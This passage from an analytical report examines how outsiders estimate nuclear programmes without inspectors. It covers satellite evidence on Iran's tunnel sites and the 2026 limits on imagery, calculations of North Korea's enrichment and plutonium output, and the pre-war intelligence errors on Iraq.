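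The image does not show how much uranium the truck carried, if any. If each container held 10 kg of uranium, an invented figure, the load would have been 180 kg. At 25 kg each, it would have been 450 kg, slightly more than Iran's entire stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The old inspection records, unlike the photograph, put an upper limit on the load.

In February 2026, the IAEA raised images of vehicle traffic with Iran. It asked to verify the design and inventory of every part of the tunnels that belonged to four of Iran's declared plants, as it told its Board later that month. It did not claim that uranium was leaving. This was a sensible use of ambiguous evidence, because the traffic gave the agency a reason to look inside, but only a visit could show what the vehicles had been doing.

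Satellites are good at showing bomb damage, but the IAEA could not use them to check Iran's claim that the enrichment plant it declared at Isfahan in June 2025 had been attacked. In June 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's precise location, so it had no image of the plant to interpret. It had offered in February to examine the plant's design at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation if Iran would not allow this at the site. The agency would have learned more from a set of plans and an address than from another year of photographs of the surrounding area.

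### The mountain site near Natanz

Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, which Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, is a tunnel complex about two kilometres south of the Natanz enrichment plant. In 2020 the head of Iran's nuclear programme announced an underground centrifuge assembly hall near Natanz, to replace a workshop damaged in suspected Israeli sabotage. The IAEA has asked for access to the site and information about it, but Iran has reportedly never answered.

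The CSIS study, by Joseph Rodgers and Douglas Comstock, covers the site from 2020 to the summer of 2026. They looked for changes in Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images, then examined sharper images from 9 July and 9 August 2026. They found heavy construction until April 2024, less change until January 2026, and then the busiest period on the roads in the site's history.

Combining optical and radar satellite data helped to interpret the last period. Fresh digging exposes bare soil, which optical images detect. In 2026 the radar echoes grew stronger along every road while the area of bare soil fell, which suggested traffic or hard surfaces on ground that workers were no longer digging up. Sharper images then showed new concrete on the roads and around the tunnel entrances, and smaller spoil heaps. Up to this point the interpretation stays close to what the images show, and all three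 sets of images support it.

CSIS also infers, with less certainty, that work has probably moved from digging tunnels to fitting them out. This is reasonable, because builders often clear away spoil when excavation ends, but no image shows the inside. CSIS further suggests that the site is not yet capable of enrichment, because construction continues, security within the site has not increased, and there are no vehicles or equipment unconnected with building work. The construction is well documented. The absence of other vehicles is weaker evidence, because the study lists only two sharp images from 2026, a month apart, and its other optical images are too coarse to identify a truck. CSIS itself writes that it would need to study daily activity to establish the site's normal pattern.

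CSIS also considers a report that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved centrifuges and parts into the mountain in the autumn of 2025. It can neither confirm nor refute this, because a few truck deliveries would have left little trace in the radar record, particularly at a building site where trucks regularly come and go. CSIS calls the site's closeness to Natanz suspicious, but a location two kilometres away would be equally suitable for the assembly hall Iran announced and for a secret enrichment plant.

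Estimates of the tunnels' depth have a similar weakness. An Associated Press report carried by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, describes entrances 6 metres wide and 8 metres tall. It also reports that experts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies used the size of the spoil heaps, with other satellite data, to put the facility 80 to 100 metres underground. Spoil is a better guide to volume than to depth. Broken rock takes up more space than solid rock, perhaps 1.5 times as much, so the length of a tunnel is roughly:

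length = spoil volume ÷ (1.5 × cross-section)

A hypothetical heap of 72,000 cubic metres of excavated rock would correspond to one kilometre of tunnel measuring 6 metres by 8 in cross-section, assuming the rock takes up 1.5 times its original volume once dug out. The same heap could have come from a shorter tunnel with a large hall at the end. CSIS points out that a tunnel that slopes down produces as much spoil as one that runs level or slopes up. Analysts can measure the height of the mountain above the entrances, but they have to guess where the rooms are beneath it.

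A second set of tunnels nearby could also cause confusion. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes an older complex in the same area, associated with the enrichment plant, where Iran was also strengthening the entrances in September 2025. The institute did not consider the newer site operational in June 2025, and it leaves open what Iran may have moved into the older one. A report of centrifuges "under the mountain at Natanz" could refer to either complex, and images that show no delivery to one would not rule out a delivery to the other.

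Satellite images also cannot always show whether a state has kept a promise. In a memorandum of 17 June 2026 with the United States, Iran promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme. CSIS found that building at the mountain continued at a high rate while the memorandum was in force. Whether this broke the promise depends on whether "status quo" meant the facilities as they stood that day or included work already under way.

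### Gaps, look-alikes and expectations

Satellites miss most brief events because they are somewhere else at the time. Suppose that a satellite photographs a site once a day and that a truck is outdoors for one hour, at a random time. The chance that it appears in a picture is 1 in 24, or about 4%. For repeated trips at independent random times, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/24)ⁿ

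If a satellite takes one image a day at a random time, it has a 1 in 24 chance of photographing a trip that is visible for an hour. The chance of photographing at least one trip is 35% over ten trips and 99% over a hundred. With one image a week, the chance for each trip falls to 1 in 168, and the chance of photographing at least one of a hundred trips is only 45%. A wall that takes a month to build would appear in several weekly images.

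These figures are generous because they assume clear skies, pictures sharp enough to show a truck, and trips made at random times. Most optical satellites pass over at about the same hour each morning, and a host that knows this can schedule trips for other hours. Radar provides some coverage at night, but free radar images are too coarse to identify a particular vehicle. The calculation also covers only the chance of photographing the truck, and an analyst must still recognise that it matters.

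Analysts can also mistake ordinary sites for nuclear ones because they look alike from above. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 1,000 guarded tunnel sites, of which 10 contain secret nuclear work. An analyst has a checklist of suspicious features that fits 9 of those 10, but also fits 5% of the other 990, or about 50 ordinary military tunnels. Only 9 of the 59 sites that fit the checklist, about 15%, would be nuclear. This problem is common when secret sites are rare, since most of the sites that fit even a good checklist will be innocent. A tip from another source can greatly improve the odds by reducing the number of places to search, but it can also bias the analyst, who now expects the images to show a nuclear site.

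A covered truck at Pickaxe Mountain may look like a centrifuge delivery to someone who believes the Israeli report about the site, and like building supplies to someone who doubts it. American analysts misread images of Iraq in this way before the 2003 invasion. Analysts can reduce this bias by writing down beforehand what each explanation predicts and by showing the images to a colleague who has not heard the claim.

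Summaries of satellite studies can also overstate how certain the findings are. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, a Mexican university's summary of the CSIS study, says that satellite data "confirms" that the site is not yet operational. CSIS wrote more cautiously that its observations "suggest" the site is not yet capable of enrichment and that there is reason to doubt that Iran is enriching uranium there. The summary also cites a lack of radiation signatures as evidence, although the study relied on optical and radar images, which do not measure radiation.

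### Images withheld during the 2026 war

Independent analysts depend on commercial satellite images, and companies began restricting them within a week of the war's start on 28 February 2026. CJR reports that on 6 March Planet delayed the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it began withholding images of the region indefinitely, including those taken since about 9 March, with exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest. Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'* cites an expert from the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy organisation, who said this appeared to be the first restriction on such a large region.

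The companies gave differing accounts of the US government's role. In March, Planet and its competitor Vantor both said no government had ordered their limits, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). Vantor told CJR it had received no explicit request. US law has allowed the government to order such restrictions since the 1990s, a power known as shutter control, but CJR reports that no administration has formally used it.

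Planet said it was withholding the pictures because an enemy could use them to target American and allied forces. That is a serious concern for recent images, but it does not easily justify an indefinite hold. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, and he guessed that the longer delay was due to embarrassment over what earlier images had revealed. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from American companies, and Iran had other sources. None of this establishes the government's motive. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) presents concealment as the purpose in its headline, but its summary of the New York Times reporting describes only new pressure on companies to withhold images.

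In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East images. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that by the end of November the company was again limiting them at Washington's request, and that the limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

European data remained available, with shorter delays. Malagis' *EU Imposes 24 Hour Delay on Copernicus Sentinel Data* (2026) describes the delay that the European Union ordered in July on Sentinel images of part of the Gulf of Oman. The EU later withdrew the published text. In October the investigative group Bellingcat reported similar delays that began in late March over Gaza, Israel and several stretches of sea. The European Commission confirmed in November that restrictions existed but did not confirm which areas they covered. Bellingcat's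 list, as reported by Libnanews, does not include Isfahan or Natanz.

For Iran's nuclear sites, the effect was greatest when analysts were trying to check fast events. Slow changes remained visible because CSIS could still assemble six years of Sentinel data and buy a sharp picture from Airbus, a European company. CSIS reported that no optical images from after 21 July, when President Trump threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, were on sale, but its own sources include a Satellogic picture from 9 August. Even with that picture, it had far too few sharp images to follow daily traffic. An analyst who had to wait 14 days for a picture would use up nearly half of the month in which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium.

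The restrictions also made companies' own claims harder to test. In early March, Vantor wrote that its images showed reconstruction at several Iranian nuclear and missile sites. This may be compatible with Grossi's remark in October that he saw no rebuilding, since the two statements were made months apart and "reconstruction" can mean anything from covering a damaged roof to restoring a plant. With a full series of sharp images, outside analysts could have compared the same buildings themselves. They may be able to do so if the withheld images are released, but by then governments may already have acted on one of the two accounts.

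In December, officials in Washington were considering tighter control of commercial satellites. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. It also quoted an American space official who warned that China could easily supply pictures of the same areas.

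Pictures from a government with a stake in the dispute need extra checking, but they can still be useful. When Iran released images of damage to American bases, reporters at the Washington Post compared them with older Planet pictures and coarser European ones. According to CJR, the comparison suggested the Iranian images were genuine, and the reporters eventually counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 sites. They also found ten in Planet's archive that Iran's images had not shown. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that Planet's recent pictures would have allowed a more precise count.

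## Estimating output from outside: North Korea since 2009

North Korea has been the longest test of how much outsiders can learn about a nuclear programme without inspectors. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since they left Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, in April 2009. Satellite images show new buildings but not how many kilograms of weapons material they produce. Other governments want to know that figure, so analysts estimate it from the few things they can see. North Korea has occasionally revealed the inside of its plants, which has let analysts check some earlier estimates.

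### From floor area to kilograms of uranium

To estimate how much highly enriched uranium a centrifuge plant could make, analysts combine four numbers:

annual output = machines × work per machine × share of the year in operation ÷ work per kilogram

"Work" here is separative work, the usual measure of how much enriching a centrifuge does. Its unit is the SWU. The work needed for a given product is:

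SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

F, P, f, p and w mean the same as in the calculation for Iran's uranium, and W is the weight of the waste. Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium, which is 0.711% U-235, takes 218 kg of feed and about 193 SWU if the waste contains 0.3% U-235. Lowering the U-235 left in the waste to 0.2% cuts the feed to 176 kg but raises the work to about 227 SWU. Outsiders do not know which waste level North Korea prefers, so they assume 200 SWU per kilogram or a little more.

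Satellite images give the number of machines indirectly. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, measured the central hall of a building then under construction at about 95 metres by 24, or 2,280 square metres. In North Korea's existing halls, they calculated, each machine took up between 0.5 and 0.7 square metres. Centrifuges work in cascades, linked groups that pass the gas from one machine to the next, and the two researchers' figures put 164 machines in each cascade. They considered 24, 28 and 32 cascades for the new hall. The middle case works out like this:

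28 cascades × 164 = 4,592 machines

4,592 machines × 4 SWU = 18,368 SWU a year

18,368 SWU ÷ 215 SWU per kg = about 85 kg a year

The other two cases gave 73 kg and 98 kg. Lewis and Lair applied the same method to the halls that North Korea had already built:

| Hall | Completed | Machines | Highly enriched uranium (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson | 2003 | 3,936 | 73 |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 1,968 | 37 |
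| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 2,624 | 49 |
| Yongbyon annex | 2022 | 1,968 | 37 |
| Kangson annex | 2024 | 1,968 | 37 |
| **Total (before rounding)** | | **12,464** | **232** |

The least certain number is the 4 SWU that each centrifuge reportedly produces in a year. It comes from a North Korean engineer, who told American visitors in 2010 that a plant with 2,000 centrifuges had a capacity of 8,000 SWU. No outsider has tested one of the centrifuges. Robert Carlin and Siegfried Hecker, two of those visitors, warned in 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) that all estimates of capacity relied on their judgement that the rotors were made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. If North Korea had to use aluminium, the estimates would be four times too high. Lewis and Lair consider 4 SWU plausible because it fits both the Pakistani design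 that North Korea acquired in the 1990s and customs data on parts it imported in the early 2000s. This separate evidence is useful, but it concerns what North Korea bought over 20 years ago.

Analysts also have to judge what the machines are making. North Korea's light-water reactor at Yongbyon needs about four tonnes of low-enriched fuel for a full load. By Hecker's figures, the 2010 plant could produce two tonnes a year, so a full load would take two years. In that time, the plant could instead make about 80 kg of highly enriched uranium. The cascades visible in state photographs look like designs for low-enriched uranium, according to *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* (2025), a study by VERTIC, a British non-profit that specialises in verification. VERTIC adds that other cascades may be set up for weapons material, or that North Korea may pass the same uranium through several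 times. An annual estimate that assumes every machine is making weapons material is therefore an upper limit.

### From running time to plutonium

North Korea's older reactor at Yongbyon, known by its nominal electrical output of 5 megawatts, makes plutonium as it burns natural uranium. A rule of thumb for reactors of this type is about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day:

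plutonium = heat output × days in operation × 0.9 g

Analysts estimate how many days the reactor runs by watching for warm water and steam. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) reports that, in the year to August 2024, the reactor shut down 11 times for a few days each and once for up to 26 days. If the short stops averaged three days, it ran for about 307 days. At an assumed 20 megawatts of heat, that would make 5.5 kg of plutonium, close to the maximum of 6 kg a year given in 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021). The reactor's power is less certain than the number of days because it is harder to judge from outside.

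The plutonium stays in the fuel until chemists separate it in a nearby laboratory, which needs steam from a coal-fired plant. Burkhard and Bridges (2025), in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, describe a separation campaign that began in late January 2025 and showed signs of continuing until September. They consider 4 to 6 kg a reasonable estimate of the plutonium recovered. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, put the amount for 2025 at 16 kg, according to Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026). The old reactor cannot make 16 kg in a year, but it could in about 2.7 years at its maximum rate, and fuel typically stays in it for two to three years. The two estimates may therefore differ over how much fuel the laboratory processed, which observers cannot determine from the steam plant's smoke.

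Estimating the newer light-water reactor's plutonium output requires its power level as well as its running time. In December 2023, the IAEA saw ice melting where the reactor's cooling water entered the river and concluded that the reactor had started up. Burkhard and Bridges cite the agency's later estimate that it ran for about 70% of the year to August 2025, but without knowing its power, they can say only that the fuel may contain several kilograms of plutonium. They also do not know whether North Korea can separate plutonium from that type of fuel. If it can, and the reactor runs well, the reactor could add as much as 20 kg a year, more than three times the old reactor's maximum.

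### The hall that outsiders missed

In September 2009, five months after expelling the inspectors, North Korea told the UN Security Council that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. Outsiders already suspected an enrichment programme, but thought it was small. On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials showed a plant at Yongbyon to Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two colleagues from Stanford University. Hecker had expected a "couple of dozen" centrifuges, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010). From an observation deck he saw two long halls full of them, and the chief process engineer told him there were 2,000 in six cascades. Hecker wrote in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) that this was significantly more than he and most other analysts had estimated.

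The plant was inside a former fuel factory that Hecker had visited in February 2008. His hosts said that conversion work had begun in April 2009, the month the inspectors left, and had ended a few days before his latest visit. For about 19 months, workers gutted and refitted a building at the country's best-known nuclear site without outside analysts recognising what they were doing. Satellites could photograph the new blue roof, which had many possible explanations, but a resident inspector would have seen the equipment being installed.

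Hecker's visit also allowed only a limited check. It lasted three and a half hours, including a stop at a reactor construction site, and his hosts hurried him along. He could not confirm that the centrifuges were running. But he reasonably inferred from their number that North Korea probably had another site, because it could not have built so large a plant without first testing cascades elsewhere.

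Lewis and Lair now date the first Kangson hall to 2003, seven years before Hecker's visit. Researchers first publicly named Kangson as a suspected enrichment plant in 2018, and experts were still arguing about it when Carlin and Hecker wrote in September 2024. If the 2003 date is right, the hall stood for 15 years before it was publicly identified, although intelligence agencies may have known about it much earlier. Hecker had been right that another plant existed, but he could not infer where it was or how many machines it contained.

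### Photographs from the state media

On 13 September 2024 North Korea's state media published pictures of its leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among centrifuges. A second set followed in January 2025. The captions did not give locations, but Lewis and Lair matched the first set to Kangson and the second to Yongbyon. Such pictures let analysts count rows, measure the space between machines and compare the pipework, which satellite images cannot show because the roof hides them.

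The estimates depended most on the assumed spacing between centrifuges. According to Deccan Herald's *Photos show North Korea expanding uranium enrichment plant*, analysts noticed an annex at Yongbyon within weeks of construction starting in September 2021, and judged that its 1,000 square metres could hold 1,000 centrifuges. Using the photographs, Lewis and Lair put 1,968 machines in the same annex. The first analysts measured the building almost correctly but apparently underestimated its contents by half because they allowed too much room for each machine.

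VERTIC also revised its estimates after the photographs. It had calculated that North Korea could have produced between 280 kg and 2.1 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by the end of 2023. Its new estimate was a maximum of between 1.8 and 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025. The range is much narrower because VERTIC settled on one group of its earlier scenarios, and higher because the newer halls were more crowded. Both estimates are of what North Korea could have made, so the actual stock may be smaller.

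Pictures of the outside of a centrifuge are not enough to determine its performance. Carlin and Hecker saw extra pipes, probably for cooling, which suggested faster rotors, perhaps made of composite material. They expected only a modest gain in performance because the machines were not longer than the earlier ones and Iran had struggled with composite rotors. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) describes a more advanced design than the one Hecker saw in 2010. VERTIC found that the machines' exteriors were consistent with the older type and assumed 3.7 to 4.7 SWU per machine.

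North Korea has an interest in appearing strong, and it chooses what to photograph. Filling a hall with fake centrifuges would be expensive, and analysts could expose the fakes if they did not fit the building's dimensions. Leaving real machines switched off, or photographing only the best hall, would be much harder to detect. The pictures are therefore better evidence of how many machines a hall holds than of how much uranium it enriches.

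### The second enrichment plant at Yongbyon

Outsiders did much better with the next plant. Images showed workers digging foundations in mid-December 2024, and by early June 2025 the building was largely complete on the outside. On 9 June 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's Board that its dimensions and features resembled those of Kangson. Independent analyses reached the same view that month, including 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025). Cooling units, a power line and high walls then appeared, and each made it more likely that the building was for enrichment.

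CSIS's Beyond Parallel project still called the plant "suspected" in April 2026. It recalled Kumchang-ni, a tunnel site that American officials had suspected of nuclear work until a visit in 1999 found none. But on 3 June 2026 state media showed Kim at a newly opened plant, and within days Grossi said that its interior matched the new building, according to Davenport's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). In a report dated 28 August, the IAEA identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant. Its analysts had compared photographs of Kim's visit with satellite images taken during construction, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. They found cascades on two floors and room for up to 28 cascades.

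Outsiders had therefore suspected the plant's purpose within six months of the first digging, and a year before North Korea displayed it. Lewis and Lair had even used 28 cascades as their middle case, but they had calculated the area of only one floor. Beyond Parallel, like Burkhard and Bridges, had noticed the building's two storeys or two rows of windows, but had described a high central hall like the one at Kangson. The images showed the building's height, but analysts assumed that the space inside was open.

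The number of centrifuges is still in dispute. VERTIC counted about 9,184, or 328 per cascade, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) gives one expert's figure of about 4,600, or 164 per cascade. If both floors are as large as the hall that Lewis and Lair measured, VERTIC's count works out at 0.5 square metres per centrifuge, the same as in the most crowded earlier hall. The lower count works out at 1 square metre, more than in any earlier hall. This comparison supports VERTIC's count, provided that centrifuges fill both floors.

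38 North pairs the lower count with another expert's estimate that the plant could make 100 to 200 kg a year. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 4,600 machines at 4 SWU each would produce about 86 kg a year and would need more than 9 SWU each to reach 200 kg. State media claimed that the plant uses "more sophisticated technologies", but outsiders have no measurement to support so large an improvement.

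### Current estimates

The main estimates of North Korea's capacity to make highly enriched uranium are:

| Estimate | Coverage | Kilograms a year |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean intelligence | Yongbyon and Kangson, before the new plant | 200–240 |
| Lewis and Lair, June 2025 | Yongbyon and Kangson, before the new plant | 232 |
| VERTIC, June 2026 | Before the new plant | about 215 |
| Lewis and Lair, June 2025 | New plant (forecast) | 73–98 |
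| 38 North, July 2026 | New plant | 100–200 |
| VERTIC, June 2026 | New plant | about 160 |
| VERTIC, June 2026 | All known plants | up to 375 |

The South Korean figure comes from The Korea Daily's *South Korea assesses North Korea's newly unveiled HEU facility as Yongbyon*. In November 2026 Lair identified an extension to the original Yongbyon plant and estimated that it could produce a further 37 kg a year if North Korea fills it with about 2,000 centrifuges, as it appears to have done in a similar annex at Kangson. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's Yongbyon expansion raises uranium output concerns* reports that he also thought the extension might be for offices, storage, control equipment or upgrades to the existing machines. Adding his 37 kg to VERTIC's total gives about 410 kg, which assumes that the extension holds centrifuges and that every machine is used to make weapons material.

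The close agreement between the first three estimates is less reassuring than it looks. VERTIC's estimate and Lewis and Lair's both assume about 4 SWU per machine, so both would be wrong if the rotors were aluminium. VERTIC's figure would then fall from 375 kg to about 94 kg. In *Estimating North Korea's Nuclear Material Inventory*, VERTIC and two partner institutes acknowledge that they drew many assumptions from other analysts, and they question how independent their results are.

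A smaller difference comes from the work assumed per kilogram. Hecker's figures imply 200 SWU per kilogram. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) gives the total capacity behind VERTIC's 375 kg as 90,900 SWU a year, or about 242 SWU per kilogram. At 200 SWU per kilogram, the same machines would produce about 455 kg a year.

The estimates also offer a check on Kim's claim that capacity more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. By Lewis and Lair's figures, the halls completed by 2013 could make 159 kg a year and those completed by 2024 could make 232 kg, an increase of 46%. Adding their forecast for the new plant would bring the total to roughly double the 159 kg, and using VERTIC's forecast instead would bring it to well over double. Kim's claim is plausible if he counted the new plant, which was still being fitted out when the period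 ended.

### How errors grow into warheads

If analysts miss an enrichment hall, the error in their estimate of total output grows every year. Suppose an analyst believes North Korea has 12,000 centrifuges, each with a capacity of 4 SWU a year and running 80% of the time, and that a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 215 SWU. The table compares this estimate with three other possibilities. One weapon's worth is taken to be 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, in line with the IAEA's significant quantity.

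| Machines and running time | Kilograms a year | After five years (kg) | Weapons' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 at 80% | 179 | 893 | 32 |
| 15,000 at 80% | 223 | 1,116 | 40 |
| 12,000 at 50% | 112 | 558 | 20 |
| 15,000 at 100% | 279 | 1,395 | 50 |

A hidden hall with 3,000 machines makes a difference of 45 kg in the first year, less than two weapons' worth. After five years the difference is 223 kg, or eight weapons' worth. The error accumulates because the same machines are missing from the calculation every year, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over time. Two errors in the same direction multiply, so in the last row, where machines and running time are each 25% higher than the analyst believed, output is 56% higher.

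Running time is particularly easy to get wrong. Workers finished the outside of the Kangson annex in early April 2024, but the IAEA reported signs of operation only from January 2026. An analyst who counted 37 kg a year from the day the annex looked finished would have overestimated its output by about 65 kg. Outward signs can also be misleading. By 2021 workers had removed all six visible cooling units from the original Yongbyon plant, and analysts writing for 38 North asked that September whether it had stopped. Construction of its annex began the same month. By 2024 the IAEA saw indications that the plant was operating, but Burkhard and Bridges still could not tell how North Korea cooled it.

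VERTIC and its partners deal with such doubts by running a model of the whole fuel cycle many times. Each run draws values for up to 70 uncertain quantities, such as reactor power and start dates, from ranges the modellers consider realistic. They also compare 48 scenarios for highly enriched uranium, some with an undiscovered plant and some with better centrifuges. The resulting range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure would, but it reflects only the possibilities the modellers thought to include.

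Estimating the number of warheads from a stock of material requires further assumptions. If a skilled designer needed 15 kg of uranium per weapon instead of 28 kg, the 893 kg in the first row would be enough for about 60 weapons rather than 32. Hydrogen bombs may also use highly enriched uranium, and some material is always in storage or in the factory. At 28 kg each, VERTIC's estimate of up to 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes would supply 64 to 93 weapons, before counting plutonium. Carlin and Hecker thought in 2024 that North Korea had enough highly enriched uranium for about 50 tactical weapons, but that the true number could be much higher or much lower.

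Published counts of warheads are closer together than the uncertainty about the material would suggest. Davenport cites an estimate of about 60 from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, in March 2026. In August President Trump gave the number as 57, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026). Trump may have been repeating an intelligence estimate based on secret sources, but without knowing the number's source, outsiders cannot tell whether it confirms the public estimate or merely repeats it.

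### "Limited" and "declining"

In August 2018 the IAEA told its member states that its knowledge of North Korea's programme was limited and that, "as further nuclear activities take place in the country, this knowledge is declining", as quoted by SpaceWar. In its 2024 report the agency still called its knowledge "limited" but did not repeat that it was declining. In the same report it tracked the Kangson annex from the first work in February 2024 to a finished exterior about two months later. The agency was even quicker to report construction in 2026. Grossi told the Board on 18 November that the latest Yongbyon extension had been under construction since mid-September and was complete on the outside by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

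Since its inspectors left North Korea in 2009, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has learned more about the outside of the country's nuclear buildings while losing track of what happens inside them. In April 2009 its inspectors were still at Yongbyon, checking that known facilities remained shut or sealed. North Korea has since restarted its old reactor, opened a new one and built enrichment halls that no IAEA inspector has ever entered. Each hall found by satellite adds a building to the agency's list, but also adds machines it has never counted and uranium it has never weighed. In 2024 the IAEA wrote that without access it could not confirm how any of the facilities were configured or whether they were operating.

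The speed of recent discoveries is also weak evidence of how quickly analysts would find plants in places that nobody is watching. Analysts recognised the second Yongbyon plant quickly because it stood at a known nuclear site and looked like Kangson. They would have neither clue for an underground hall elsewhere. Chung said in 2025 that North Korea was running four enrichment facilities, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) names Kusong as a suspected site alongside Yongbyon and Kangson. Lewis and Lair do not list Kusong in their table, so their total of 232 kg is missing a plant's output every year if centrifuges are running there.

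## Human sources and official estimates: Iraq after 1998

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of North Korea's programme, because North Korea decides what they see, but they were eventually able to check their estimates of Iraq's. After the US-led invasion of March 2003, investigators entered the suspected sites, read the files and questioned the scientists. They could then compare their findings with what American intelligence agencies had believed more than four years after UN inspectors left. The agencies had been wrong about Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

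Two official inquiries traced the errors to their sources. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in July 2004. President George W. Bush appointed the other inquiry, the WMD Commission, led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman. It interviewed hundreds of people and read thousands of documents. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. The report's Iraq chapter, *Case Study*, sets out the evidence behind each judgement.

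### What the agencies lost in 1998

Two UN bodies inspected Iraq from 1991. The IAEA covered nuclear work, and a special commission, UNSCOM, covered biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In the summer of 1991 the IAEA confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted to a large programme. In early 1995 UNSCOM showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its civilian industry could use. That August Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then released a large cache of documents and admitted that it had made biological weapons. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Iraq's main biological weapons plant in 1996.

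American agencies believed that Iraq still had chemical weapons mainly because of gaps between what Iraq had declared and what UNSCOM had found. One gap grew in July 1998, when inspectors found air force papers showing that Iraq had used fewer chemical munitions against Iran in the 1980s than outsiders had thought, so more might be left. Iraq refused to let the inspectors keep the papers. Such a gap, like material unaccounted for in a nuclear balance, justifies an investigation, but the missing items may have been hidden, destroyed without a record, or recorded in error and never existed.

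The Senate committee found that the agencies had relied too heavily on UN information and had not built up enough collection of their own to replace it when the inspectors left (reproduced in OnTheIssues, *the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq*, 2004). After 1998 the CIA had no human source inside Iraq reporting on these weapons, according to the committee's press release in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004). The WMD Commission found that by 2001 the CIA had only a handful of Iraqi agents of any kind. The agencies relied instead on defectors and foreign intelligence services, as Kerr explains in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004).

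Their first assessments after the withdrawal were cautious. In 1997 they had estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a nuclear weapon, but could not tell whether that period had already begun. In 1999 they noted that the inspectors' absence gave Iraq more opportunity for secret work, but acknowledged that they had no specific evidence of any. In December 2000 they still saw no major steps towards a new nuclear programme. These conclusions were sensible, because the withdrawal of inspectors makes cheating easier but is not evidence of it.

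### The estimate of October 2002

A National Intelligence Estimate is meant to be the most authoritative joint assessment that the American agencies produce. Congress requested one on Iraq in September 2002, and the agencies finished it within weeks. Its main judgements, and what investigators later found, were:

| Subject | Judgement in October 2002 | Main basis | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
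| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and could have a weapon within the decade | Aluminium tubes | Programme ended in 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories | One defector | No stockpiles or mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100–500 tonnes | Satellite images of trucks | No stockpile and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
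| Drones | Probably meant to spread biological agents | Iraq's past programmes and the drones' capabilities | Built for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Some exceeded the UN's 150 km limit; Iraq also kept some old Scuds | Missile tests; gaps in Iraq's accounts | Correct about the range, wrong about the Scuds |

The agencies expressed "high confidence" in the biological and chemical judgements and "moderate confidence" in the nuclear one.

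### The aluminium tubes

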